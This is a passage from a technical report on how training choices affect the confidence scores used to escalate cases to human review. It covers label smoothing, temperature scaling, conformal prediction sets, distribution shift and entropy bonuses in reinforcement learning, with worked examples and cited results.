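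The benefit of label smoothing shrank in smaller models with large vocabularies. LLaMA3 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters gained much less than the 8-billion version. Huang and colleagues explain this with a lower limit on entropy. A model with a small internal representation and a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability very tightly, so it has less overconfidence for smoothing to remove. Gemma2-2B is small and has an even larger vocabulary, but it improved a great deal. They attribute this partly to a cap on its raw scores.

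These results show better calibration, but they rely mainly on ECE and a close variant, neither of which measures whether right answers still rank above wrong ones. In the image experiments, ECE often improved while the ranking got worse, which is a good reason to worry that the same happened here. The gradient argument also applies to any softmax model trained with smoothed cross-entropy, whatever the data.

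The size of the effect is less clear. Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned from a lot of unsmoothed text, whereas Xia and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks from scratch. The cap on confidence also differs. With 256,000 tokens and α = 0.1, a model that perfectly fits the smoothed targets gives each token a probability of at most almost exactly 0.90. For a 20-token answer, the cap is then 0.12 if the score is the product of the token probabilities and 0.90 if it is their geometric mean. On a multiple-choice question, a score that compares the answer letters with one another can still come very close to 1, because each wrong letter has a target of only 0.0000004. The improved calibration in these tests may therefore not have come from the cap that limits an image classifier.

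Preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers that people have ranked, can also use smoothed labels. With only two outcomes, α = 0.1 sets a target of 0.95 for the preferred answer and 0.05 for the other. This limits how strongly the model can favor one answer over another. But a preferred answer isn't necessarily correct, since people can prefer the better of two wrong answers, so the image results are weak evidence of how smoothing preference labels affects an escalation signal.

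The direct test for fine-tuned models would be to train them with and without smoothing and compare the risk–coverage curves, especially at the low error rates where the image classifiers failed.

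## Temperature scaling after training

Temperature scaling is a correction that developers fit after training, using held-out labeled cases and without changing the network's weights, so it is not a training regularizer. It is often the last step before a score is compared with a threshold, so it sets the level of many deployed scores. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, call it arguably the most common calibration method.

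The method divides every raw score by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_i exp(z_i / T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures move each one toward 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and lower temperatures move the largest toward 1.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues introduced temperature scaling as a calibration method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that the networks of the time were much more overconfident than those of a decade earlier. One reason they give is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence.

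To fit T, the developer runs the trained network on the held-out cases and picks the value that gives the lowest average −log p for the correct class, the same loss that supervised training uses. Suppose a two-class network's raw scores differ by 4 on every held-out case, so its confidence is always 98%, but it is right only 88% of the time. Setting T to 2 halves the difference, which lowers the confidence to 88% and the average loss from 0.50 to 0.37. Because T is a single number, the search takes a fraction of a second.

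Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections seldom did better on images. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier for each class's raw score, but the fitted multipliers were nearly identical. Matrix scaling, which fits a matrix of weights, overfitted the held-out data and raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.5%.

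The procedure has changed little since. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which studies when reasoning models should decline to answer, tries 311 temperatures between 0.1 and 50 on up to 300 development questions.

Language models also have a sampling temperature, which uses the same formula for a different purpose. It changes which tokens the model generates, while the calibration temperature adjusts the score of an answer that already exists. Developers usually set the sampling temperature by hand to make text more varied or more predictable, not by checking answers against the truth. It can still disturb an escalation signal because it affects sampling agreement. If the model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, a sampling temperature of 0.5 makes the split 84% to 16%. Near zero, all the samples match on almost every question, so agreement contains almost no information.

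### What one number can and cannot change

Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores for an input by the same number, which keeps them in order, so the top answer and the accuracy stay the same. An escalation system depends on how inputs rank by confidence, and the number of classes determines whether temperature can change that ranking.

With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap d between the two raw scores:

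confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

A larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature, so temperature scaling preserves the ranking of cases and has the same effect as changing the threshold. Suppose the gaps in the 1,000-case example are twice as large as they should be. The three groups then score 0.997, 0.941 and 0.50 instead of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50. At a threshold of 0.90, the system acts on 900 cases and the cost is 1,000. Setting T to 2 restores the true scores and brings the cost back to 700. Raising the threshold to 0.988 without rescaling the scores leads to the same decisions.

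*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models that moderate content, reports this pattern. One fitted temperature corrected the models' overconfidence but did not change the risk–coverage curve or the rates of false alarms and misses. The choice of confidence signal did affect the risk–coverage results, which were better for all six models with token probabilities than with stated confidence or sampling agreement.

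*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case of temperature scaling, applied to the stated confidence of a model trained with RLVR. The method treats a stated confidence s as a two-class prediction, right with probability s and wrong with probability 1 − s. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best temperature was about 47.9. This turns a stated 90% into 51% and compresses the model's stated confidences, which ranged from 50% to 100%, to between 50% and 62%. The risk–coverage curve did not change, but an operator who kept a threshold of 75% would escalate every case. Rounding the scaled values to whole percentages could also erase important differences, since a stated 95% and a stated 99% both become 52%.

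With three or more classes the ranking can change. The table follows two inputs as the temperature rises.

| Raw scores | Top probability at T = 1 | Top probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.525 | 0.494 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.576 | 0.391 |

The second input ranks higher than the first at T = 1 and lower at T = 4. At low temperatures, the ranking depends mostly on the top score's lead over the runner-up, which is 0.1 for the first input and 1 for the second. At high temperatures, it depends on the top score's lead over the average score of all the classes, which is 4.03 for the first and 0.67 for the second. The order reverses at a temperature of about 1.3, well within the range developers fit in practice.

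On real networks the effect seems to be small. Rabanser and Papernot applied temperature scaling to three networks trained on CIFAR-100. Calibration improved each time, but the shortfall from the oracle hardly changed, whereas averaging five separately trained networks clearly reduced it. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) measured how well confidence separates familiar images from images of other datasets, which is related to separating right answers from wrong ones but not the same task. Scaling raised the AUROC from 94.8% to 95.3% for a network trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and from 84.0% to 85.1% for one trained on CIFAR-10.

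An operator who mainly wants a better ranking can choose T to improve it. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* picks the temperature that minimizes the area under the risk–coverage curve instead of −log p. The resulting score may be badly calibrated, so it needs its own threshold.

### Regularized networks after the correction

If adjusting one number after training can remove most overconfidence, the case for training a network to be less confident is less clear. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021) compared the two approaches in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, using image classifiers on three datasets and a text classifier on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts in 20 topics. They trained each classifier separately with plain cross-entropy, label smoothing, an L1 penalty on the raw scores, and focal loss. The table gives the ECE in percent before and after temperature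 scaling, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Plain | Label smoothing | L1 penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.03 → 0.72 | 1.84 → 1.35 | 1.85 → 1.22 | 1.01 → 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 3.00 → 1.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 2.34 → 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 → 3.11 | 5.85 → 5.22 | 13.31 → 2.71 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

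The plain network is the worst calibrated on every dataset before scaling, but the best on the three image datasets afterward. Scaling improves the regularized networks less because they have little miscalibration left that it can correct. Their fitted temperatures range only from 0.76 to 1.48, compared with 1.8 to 4.2 for the plain networks.

In a few cases, a regularizer matches or beats plain training even after scaling. On 20 Newsgroups, the L1 penalty does better, at 2.71% against 3.11%. Label smoothing on CIFAR-100 and focal loss on SVHN are practically level with plain training, given how much the runs varied. Wang and colleagues also chose each regularizer's strength by its unscaled ECE on the test data, which helps the regularizers before scaling but perhaps hurts them afterward, when a milder setting might have done better. In their tests of label smoothing, stronger smoothing led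 to a higher ECE even at the best possible temperature.

Like Zhu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suggest that the penalties erase information about how hard each case is. Networks tend to learn easy examples first. While a network is still fitting the hard examples, the regularizer is already limiting its confidence on the easy ones, so the two groups come to look alike. As evidence, they recorded the point after which the network always classified each training image correctly, and plotted the largest raw scores of early-learned and late-learned images. In the plain networks, the scores covered a wide range and the groups were partly distinct. Label smoothing and the L1 penalty each squeezed the scores together. The timing also fits this explanation, since the best achievable ECE of the smoothed CIFAR-10 network began to rise around the tenth pass through the training data.

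That evidence comes from training images, though, and ECE after scaling cannot show that information is missing, because even a constant score can have an ECE of zero. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, note that no function applied to finished probabilities can add information to them. (The swap in the three-class example doesn't contradict this, because the full list of probabilities contains the same information at every temperature and the system only reads the top one.)

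A high ECE after scaling may only mean that no single temperature can correct all the confidence errors. A higher temperature lowers every top probability, and a lower one raises them all. Suppose a regularized network assigns 90% confidence to easy cases that it gets right 99% of the time, and 75% to hard cases that it gets right 60% of the time. With two classes, a temperature of 0.48 corrects the easy cases but raises the hard ones to 91%. A temperature of 2.7 corrects the hard cases but lowers the easy ones to 69%. No temperature calibrates both groups, yet a threshold of 0.80 on the original scores separates them perfectly. The smoothed CIFAR-10 network was somewhat similar, in that its average confidence was about right but it was overconfident on its less certain predictions.

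Wang and colleagues' results with histogram binning support this reading. This method replaces each score with the accuracy of held-out cases that had similar scores, so it can raise some scores and lower others. It reduced the smoothed CIFAR-10 network's calibration error to 0.94%, close to the plain network's 0.74%. Most of the 2.54% error that remained after temperature scaling therefore came from the shape of the relationship between score and accuracy.

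The AUROC results in the previous section are better evidence of a real loss, at least for label smoothing. But "erased" is probably too strong, since logit normalization recovered much of the order on ImageNet.

Wang and colleagues also tried the opposite of a confidence penalty, a loss that gives extra weight to examples the network is already confident about. This loss made overconfidence worse before scaling, but after scaling it gave a lower ECE than plain training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Plain training did very well on SVHN, and a mild focal loss was best on 20 Newsgroups. The best level of confidence during training seems to depend on the data.

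If an operator has enough held-out cases, a low ECE straight out of training is a poor reason to choose a regularized network, because temperature scaling can usually give a plain network an equally low ECE without the damage regularization does to the ranking. Regularization may still be worthwhile for accuracy, or where labeled cases are scarce.

### Newer corrections and joint training

Temperature scaling is no longer the strongest correction on standard tests. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on image and tabular data, using a proper scoring rule so that a method could not rank first by discarding information. On tasks with more than two classes, the best method was matrix scaling with a carefully designed penalty against overfitting. Ordinary matrix scaling, which has just as many parameters, barely improved on temperature scaling. Binning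 methods scored well on ECE but often made the predictions worse overall. The benchmark doesn't cover language models, so the ranking may not apply to them.

Kalampalikis and colleagues want to make the separate step unnecessary. They train the correction together with the network, on the same data and the same loss, but let it learn more slowly than the rest. In their simplest version, the correction is the network's last layer. On CIFAR-100 this cut the average −log p to 1.08, compared with 1.78 for temperature scaling. Accuracy also rose from 65.0% to 70.5%, so part of the gain came from getting more answers right. On CIFAR-10 both methods averaged 0.38.

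*Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) also treats calibration as something that training produces. Its training objective acts on the margin (the correct class's lead over its nearest rival) and improved calibration on new data without lowering accuracy. Networks trained with the optimizer Muon had almost no calibration error on their training images but were severely overconfident on test images. A temperature fitted on the training set would not have corrected this overconfidence.

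### Prediction sets

Some systems output a set of possible answers and send the case to a human if the set is too large. Conformal prediction is a common way to build these sets. The developer picks an error rate, say 10%, and a score for how poorly a label fits an input. The developer then computes the score of the correct label for each held-out case and finds the cutoff that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new input, the set contains every label that scores below the cutoff. As long as new cases resemble the held-out ones, the set includes the right label at least 90% of the time, however inaccurate the model's probabilities are.

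Temperature scaling cannot break this guarantee, but it can change how many labels the sets contain. A popular method called adaptive prediction sets (APS) scores each label by adding up the probabilities from the largest down to that label's own. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the sums are 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 and 1, so a cutoff of 0.90 lets in two labels. At T = 2 the sums become 0.43, 0.70, 0.88 and 1, and the same cutoff lets in three.

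Dabah and Tirer prove that the cutoff also falls when the temperature rises, so the sets need not grow. They argue that it usually falls too little to prevent growth. Hard held-out cases determine the cutoff, and their probabilities are already spread out, so flattening changes them less than it changes a typical confident case.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, calibrating with a temperature of 1.52 raised the average APS set size from 5.31 labels to 9.14. About a third of the cases got a larger set and about half stayed the same. If a system escalates every set with more than five labels, an update that only improves calibration could send reviewers many more cases. The larger sets had some benefit, as coverage became more even across classes. Among the 5% of classes furthest from the 90% coverage target, the average gap shrank from 12.6 to 9.0 percentage points.

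The regularizers from the previous section enlarge the sets even more. In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the same type of network on CIFAR-100. The average APS set had 4.91 labels with no calibration method, 6.69 with temperature scaling, 11.9 with label smoothing and 12.5 with mixup, although accuracy was nearly the same throughout.

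The effect depends on how the system builds its sets. With a simpler method that compares each label's own probability with a cutoff, Dabah and Tirer found that scaling barely changed set size, from 1.62 labels to 1.57. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (Park, Matni and colleagues, 2020) used a similar rule on ImageNet and found that scaling noticeably shrank the largest sets. It allowed an error rate of only 1%, which may explain why scaling mattered more.

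Dabah and Tirer suggest using two temperatures, one for the confidence score that people see and another for building the prediction sets. The second can be much lower. Xi and colleagues reduced one ImageNet network's average set size from 20 labels to 5 by lowering the temperature from 1.3 to 0.5. Extremely low temperatures make the sets grow again because small probabilities round to zero.

### Harder cases than the held-out data

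Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out cases and future cases come from the same distribution. If the future cases are harder, the fitted temperature is usually too low. For example, the network whose raw scores always differ by 4 has a fitted temperature of 2, so it reports 88% confidence and is right 88% of the time. On harder cases where the scores still differ by 4, it might be right only 70% of the time but would still report 88%. With a threshold of 0.75, the system would act on these cases when it should escalate them. A temperature of 4.7 would correct the confidence on the hard cases, but it would also lower the confidence on the easy ones to 70%, so the system would escalate all of those too.

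Kalampalikis and colleagues measured this by fitting the temperature on normal images and testing on corrupted or rotated ones. On rotated house numbers, accuracy fell from 96% to 47%. Scaling reduced the average −log p from 5.29 to 3.05, which is still worse than the 2.30 from giving every digit a 10% chance. Giving the network's chosen digit 47% and dividing the rest equally would score 1.86. The scaled network must still have been extremely confident in many of its mistakes.

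Label smoothing did better than temperature scaling by this measure on all three shifted datasets, with 2.19 on the rotated numbers. This supports regularizing during training, but it concerns only the level of the scores. The same smoothed networks were worse than plain ones at telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones on two of the three datasets, and in Xia and colleagues' test with sketches, smoothing left more errors among the most confident predictions.

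Shift can damage the ranking as well. Rabanser and Papernot found that the risk–coverage curve moved further from the oracle's as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more heavily, and when a cancer-detection model was tested on images from a different hospital. Refitting the temperature on labeled cases from the new hospital could correct the average confidence. But because cancer detection has only two classes, the images would stay in the same order of confidence, and the same unreliable predictions would still rank above reliable ones.

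## Entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every action available in a situation. An action can be a move in a game, a call to a tool or the next token of an answer. Some escalation gates use the probability of the chosen action as a measure of confidence, or high entropy over the actions as a sign of uncertainty.

A policy can settle too early on an action that works fairly well and never discover a better one. To prevent this, developers often add an entropy bonus, α·H(π), to the reward, where H(π) = −Σ π log π is the policy's entropy and α is a coefficient they choose. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which introduced the A3C algorithm, reports that the bonus improved exploration by discouraging early convergence on policies that always take the same inferior action. Although the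 bonus is meant to help training, its effect on the policy's probabilities remains after training ends.

### What the bonus does to action probabilities

Suppose a system chooses once among several actions, and action a has expected reward q_a. Training with the bonus maximizes

Σ_a π_a·q_a + α·H(π)

To find the maximum, let π* be the softmax of the expected rewards divided by α:

π*_a = exp(q_a/α) / Z, where Z = Σ_b exp(q_b/α)

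Substituting this into the objective gives

Σ_a π_a·q_a + α·H(π) = α·log Z − α·KL(π‖π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π*. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive a more general version that penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy. A uniform reference gives the plain entropy bonus, while the KL penalty in preference training uses the earlier model as the reference.

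The formula is the same as in temperature scaling, with expected rewards replacing raw scores and α replacing T. With any positive α, every action keeps some probability, as *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also shows. Without a bonus, the best policy puts all probability on the action with the highest expected reward, however small its lead. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) traces the overconfidence of models trained with RLVR to this concentration.

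The ratio between two actions' probabilities is exp((q_a − q_b)/α), so it depends on the gap in expected reward and on α. The probability the policy gives an answer is therefore different from the answer's chance of being right. When a question has one right answer, which earns 1, and one wrong answer, which earns 0, an answer's expected reward is its chance of being right across all questions that look the same to the model. If the better answer is right 60% of the time, the gap is 0.2, and at α = 0.1 the policy gives that answer a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88. The table shows this probability for three values of α.

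| Chance that the better answer is right | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 | α = 1 | α that would calibrate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.9997 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.21 |

No single α calibrates every row. A softmax at temperature 1 returns the true chances if its inputs are their logarithms, but here the inputs are the chances themselves. At α = 0.4, the softmax probability is slightly too high for the 60% answer and too low for the 99% answer.

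An operator who keeps a fixed threshold τ on this score is in effect applying a different threshold to the true chance of being right:

½·(1 + α·ln(τ/(1 − τ)))

With τ = 0.90 and α = 0.1, this comes to 61%, so the system acts on many cases that it should escalate. At α = 0.36 it is about 90%, as intended. Above α = 0.455 it passes 100%, so the system escalates everything. The system therefore escalates too little when the coefficient is small and too much when it is large, and the range between them is narrow.

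If each of the 1,000 cases in the running example has two possible answers, α = 0.1 gives the three groups scores of 0.9999, 0.998 and 0.50, so the system acts on 900 cases and the cost rises from 700 to 1,000. At α = 1 the scores are 0.71, 0.65 and 0.50, so the system asks about every case and the cost is again 1,000. Changing the threshold to 0.999 for α = 0.1 and to 0.70 for α = 1 fixes both problems, because with two answers the score always rises with the true chance of being correct.

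With more than two possible answers, the confidence ranking can change too. At α = 0.1, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a single rival at 40% gets a confidence of 0.88. An answer with a 50% chance and five rivals at 10% each gets 0.92, because it is further ahead of each rival. The less reliable answer ranks higher, so no confidence threshold can escalate it without also escalating the more reliable one.

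The number of options also matters when the right answer is certain. Suppose one token is certainly right and 100,000 others are certainly wrong. The right token gets a probability of 0.9998 at α = 0.05, but only 0.18 at α = 0.1. In the second case, each wrong token has a tiny probability, but together they have the remaining 0.82.

This sudden change may be part of the reason that plain bonuses are hard to tune in language models. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. A coefficient of 0.001 caused no explosion in entropy, but 0.005 did, at about the 40th training step. The model's probabilities for the first token of an answer became almost uniform over the whole vocabulary, and its output turned into largely meaningless text. Jiang and colleagues blame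 the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answers, since one odd token makes the next harder to predict. (Coefficients in such experiments are not directly comparable to the α in the formula, because the training algorithm rescales the rewards and averages the bonus over tokens.)

### Entropy collapse and overconfidence

Language models trained with RLVR more often have the opposite problem, entropy collapse, in which the policy's entropy falls very low. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 math problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that samples several responses to each question and compares their rewards. They tried entropy coefficients of 0.002, 0.001, 0 (no bonus) and −0.001. The negative coefficient rewards the model for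 lowering its entropy. They then plotted the average log probability per token for right and wrong responses. This average is the logarithm of the geometric-mean confidence that some systems use for escalation.

Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities than incorrect ones. GRPO without a bonus raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. The negative coefficient strengthened both effects and the positive ones weakened them, so overconfidence was worst at −0.001, followed by 0, 0.001 and 0.002. Entropy collapse followed a similar order. At 0.002, though, entropy kept rising late in training, so the coefficient with the least overconfidence may not have been a stable choice.

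The evidence that confidence rose is fairly good, but these plots don't measure calibration error. GRPO also raised the model's average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 20% to about 44%, so some of the added confidence was justified. The narrower gap between right and wrong responses is harder to interpret. Suppose their average log probabilities go from −0.40 and −0.60 to −0.04 and −0.06. The gap shrinks tenfold, but if every response's log probability shrinks by the same factor, the order stays the same and a new threshold still works. An AUROC or a risk–coverage curve would show whether the ranking had become less accurate.

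Jin and colleagues compared the four coefficients on only this one model, but they repeated the basic finding on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model. GRPO again raised the probabilities of both right and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that an entropy bonus might substitute for calibration training because it discourages extreme probabilities on single tokens, but the paper reports no experiment testing this. The closest thing to a test here is Jin and colleagues' comparison of the four coefficients.

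Jin and colleagues also measured the model's entropy on the tokens of the question, which a system could measure before generating anything. Its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.21 for the Llama model, so both models were, if anything, slightly more accurate on questions with higher entropy. A gate that escalates questions with high prompt entropy would therefore be close to useless. This doesn't rule out using the entropy of the response.

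### Other controls on entropy

Since a fixed coefficient is hard to choose, some developers let it vary. In the adaptive scheme that Jin and colleagues tested, the developer sets a target entropy δ, and the bonus applies only while entropy is below δ. At each check, the coefficient grows by a fixed step if entropy is below δ and shrinks by the same step otherwise. When they set δ to the model's entropy before training, about 0.37, entropy fell sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target.

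Holding entropy at its old level could eventually make a model underconfident, because a model that becomes more accurate should also become more confident. The target is also an average over many tokens and questions, so a model can meet it while its entropy is too high on some and too low on others.

Clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of data can move the policy, also affects entropy. The algorithm divides a token's new probability by its old one and ignores further increases once the ratio exceeds 1.2, or further decreases once it is below 0.8. The upper limit mainly affects rare tokens. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while a token with probability 0.90 can't reach its limit at all, since that would be 1.08. So when an unusual token leads to a right answer, clipping limits how much its probability can rise, and common tokens remain more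 likely.

In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain more fully which updates raise entropy and which lower it. Rewarding a common token lowers entropy by concentrating the probability further, while rewarding a rare one raises entropy by spreading the probability out. Penalties have the opposite effects. The model samples common tokens more often, so training on right answers tends to lower entropy and training on wrong answers tends to raise it. Their formula for the change in each token's entropy had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.72 with the actual change in three models, compared with less than 0.1 for an earlier formula.

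Jin and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fit this account. The table gives entropy at the end of training and average accuracy on the five math benchmarks.

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Lower limit reduced to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Lower limit raised to 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |
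| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Only responses that scored above average | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only responses that scored below average | 0.884 | 42.7% |

Accuracy varies by about three percentage points, while entropy varies by a factor of 60. The models with clipping limits of 1.28 and 0.72 are practically equal in accuracy, but one has more than thirty times the entropy of the other. An escalation threshold based on entropy would not carry over between these models. An update that changes only a clipping limit could make a system stop escalating, or escalate all the time, with almost no change in its accuracy.

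Some of these controls may also affect how well confidence separates right responses from wrong ones. On the Llama model, training only on below-average responses left a larger gap in probability between right and wrong responses than ordinary GRPO did, while training only on above-average ones left a smaller gap. The gap could again be smaller just because all probabilities moved closer to 1.

Hao and colleagues found that giving more weight to high-entropy tokens can speed up entropy collapse rather than prevent it. Entropy changes most at these tokens, and the extra weight amplifies those changes whether entropy is rising or falling.

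### Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about the answer

An entropy bonus rewards a language model for entropy over its tokens, so variety in wording counts as much as doubt about the answer. Semantic entropy measures only doubt about the answer. For math problems, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) computes it by grouping sampled solutions that reach the same final answer.

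Varying the wording of an answer also earns the bonus without lowering expected reward, whereas moving probability to a worse answer lowers it. Suppose each complete phrasing counts as one action in the formula. The better answer is right 60% of the time and has four equally good phrasings, while the other answer is right 40% of the time and has only one. At α = 0.1, each phrasing of the better answer gets a probability of about 0.24, and the four together get about 0.97.

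A gate that uses the probability of the generated text gets 0.24 and escalates, while one that uses sampling agreement gets about 0.97 and acts. The answer's true chance of being right is 60%, so the same bonus makes the first signal much too low and the second much too high. If the rival answer has the four phrasings instead, agreement on the better answer falls to 0.65, although its chance of being right has not changed. Scores therefore depend partly on how many ways each answer can be phrased.

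*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) makes the related point that standard entropy can rise while the model spreads its probability over invalid outputs. This effect can be large when the vocabulary is large. Splitting the probability evenly between two sensible tokens gives an entropy of 0.69 nats, while putting 90% on one token and spreading the other 10% evenly over 100,000 meaningless ones gives 1.48. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) likewise warns that a plain entropy bonus may add uncertainty that carries little meaning.

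The measured benefits of a plain bonus are also modest. In *DyJR* (2026), GRPO averaged 29.7% accuracy on six benchmarks with the bonus and 29.8% without it, though this was for a single setting of the coefficient. Jin and colleagues found that responses were more varied when entropy during training was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But they measured variety by counting distinct sequences of words, so the responses may have differed in phrasing rather than in their answers.

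Entropy collapse, in contrast, does seem to affect the content of the answers. *BODHI* (2026) compares models trained with RLVR to models trained by distillation, or imitating another model's outputs. The RLVR models spread probability less widely across continuations with different meanings, and in three of four model families they lost more variety in meaning than in form. Some of the lost variety may have been bad reasoning that training should remove. If it also included reasonable alternatives, sampled answers agree more than they should, and a plain entropy bonus might restore variety only in the wording.

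Jiang and colleagues' results contain some indirect evidence on this. Their selective bonus, SIREN, counts entropy only among the more probable tokens at the positions where entropy is highest. It pulls that entropy toward its starting value instead of raising it without limit. They report accuracy for single samples and for a majority vote over several samples. If all the samples for every question agreed, the two figures would be equal, so the difference between them is a rough sign of useful disagreement.

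| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, five math benchmarks | Single sample | Majority vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.3% | 39.9% | 18.6 |
| No entropy bonus | 44.2% | 48.7% | 4.5 |
| Plain bonus | 44.5% | 49.2% | 4.7 |
| SIREN | 46.1% | 54.6% | 8.5 |

Before training, the model made more mistakes that a vote could correct, which probably explains part of the drop from 18.6 points. The three trained versions are easier to compare because their single-sample accuracy is similar. The plain bonus hardly changed the difference, while SIREN nearly doubled it. This suggests that sampling agreement would be a better escalation signal after SIREN than after a plain bonus, but the results don't test this directly, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each.

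Token entropy still contains some information about errors. *HTPO* (2026) reports that the highest-entropy tokens are mostly connectors such as "hence" and "however", where the reasoning can go different ways, and that entropy at these points is higher overall in wrong responses than in right ones. Averaging entropy over the whole response dilutes this signal with many tokens that only fill out sentences.

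Token entropy can also be low when a model is unsure of its answer. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) describes a model with half a billion parameters that answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits. The right answer was B, and five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Samples from such a low-entropy distribution would almost always agree, so the sampling temperature or the prompt must have differed between the two measurements. The example shows how far the two signals can diverge, but part of the gap comes from that difference in settings.

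### Agents that ask when entropy is high

*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (2020) proposes using policy entropy to detect unfamiliar situations. The reasoning is that good behavior is usually not random, so training should lower entropy in situations the agent has seen and leave it high elsewhere. In practice, the entropy ranges for familiar and unfamiliar situations overlap. An entropy bonus probably increases the overlap, because it keeps entropy up in familiar situations too.

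*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAGE, a method that uses entropy to decide when an agent gets help. SAGE trains a small policy on games and simulated tasks with an entropy coefficient of 0.01. At each training step, it computes the policy's entropy as a share of the maximum. If that share exceeds a fixed threshold, which was 0.75 in most of the games, the agent queries a large vision-language model and takes the action it returns. With four possible moves and a threshold of 0.75, the agent stops querying once its most likely move has a probability of about 65%, if the other three are equally likely.

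Requests were most frequent early in training and fell as entropy fell. In the six main games, the agent consulted the teacher on 1.2% to 13.3% of steps. That is efficient if the agent has learned the task, but Bonetta and colleagues warn that a policy can become confident without becoming competent. In one game, the agent has to build a formula that equals 12 from two playing cards. It stopped sending requests almost immediately and its score never rose above zero. The task was learnable, since the same agent reached the top score of 10 with a different teacher model. (The agent stored earlier advice and reused it in identical situations, so the number of requests understates how often its entropy was high.)

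Bad advice can make this worse. The agent also learns to imitate the actions its teacher suggests, and Bonetta and colleagues note that copying a plausible mistake concentrates the policy on it. This lowers entropy in similar situations, so the agent is less likely to ask for advice there again. The same could happen to a system that learns from human reviewers who are sometimes wrong.

Entropy can also trigger needless requests. Bonetta and colleagues acknowledge that it does not distinguish real uncertainty from having several good actions. If two routes both reach the goal every time, the best policy under an entropy bonus gives each a probability of 0.5. An agent choosing between only those two would have the highest possible entropy even though it has nothing to ask about.

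In tasks with several steps, the bonus can also distort the policy's probabilities by favoring actions that leave more choices later. In the version that Schulman and colleagues analyze, an action's expected reward includes the bonuses the agent will collect later. Suppose two actions are equally likely to succeed, but one leaves a single way to finish and the other leaves ten equally good ways. The best policy then gives the second action a probability of 0.91, although it is no more likely to work. A3C's simpler bonus counts only the entropy at the current step, so it does not reward an action for later choices.

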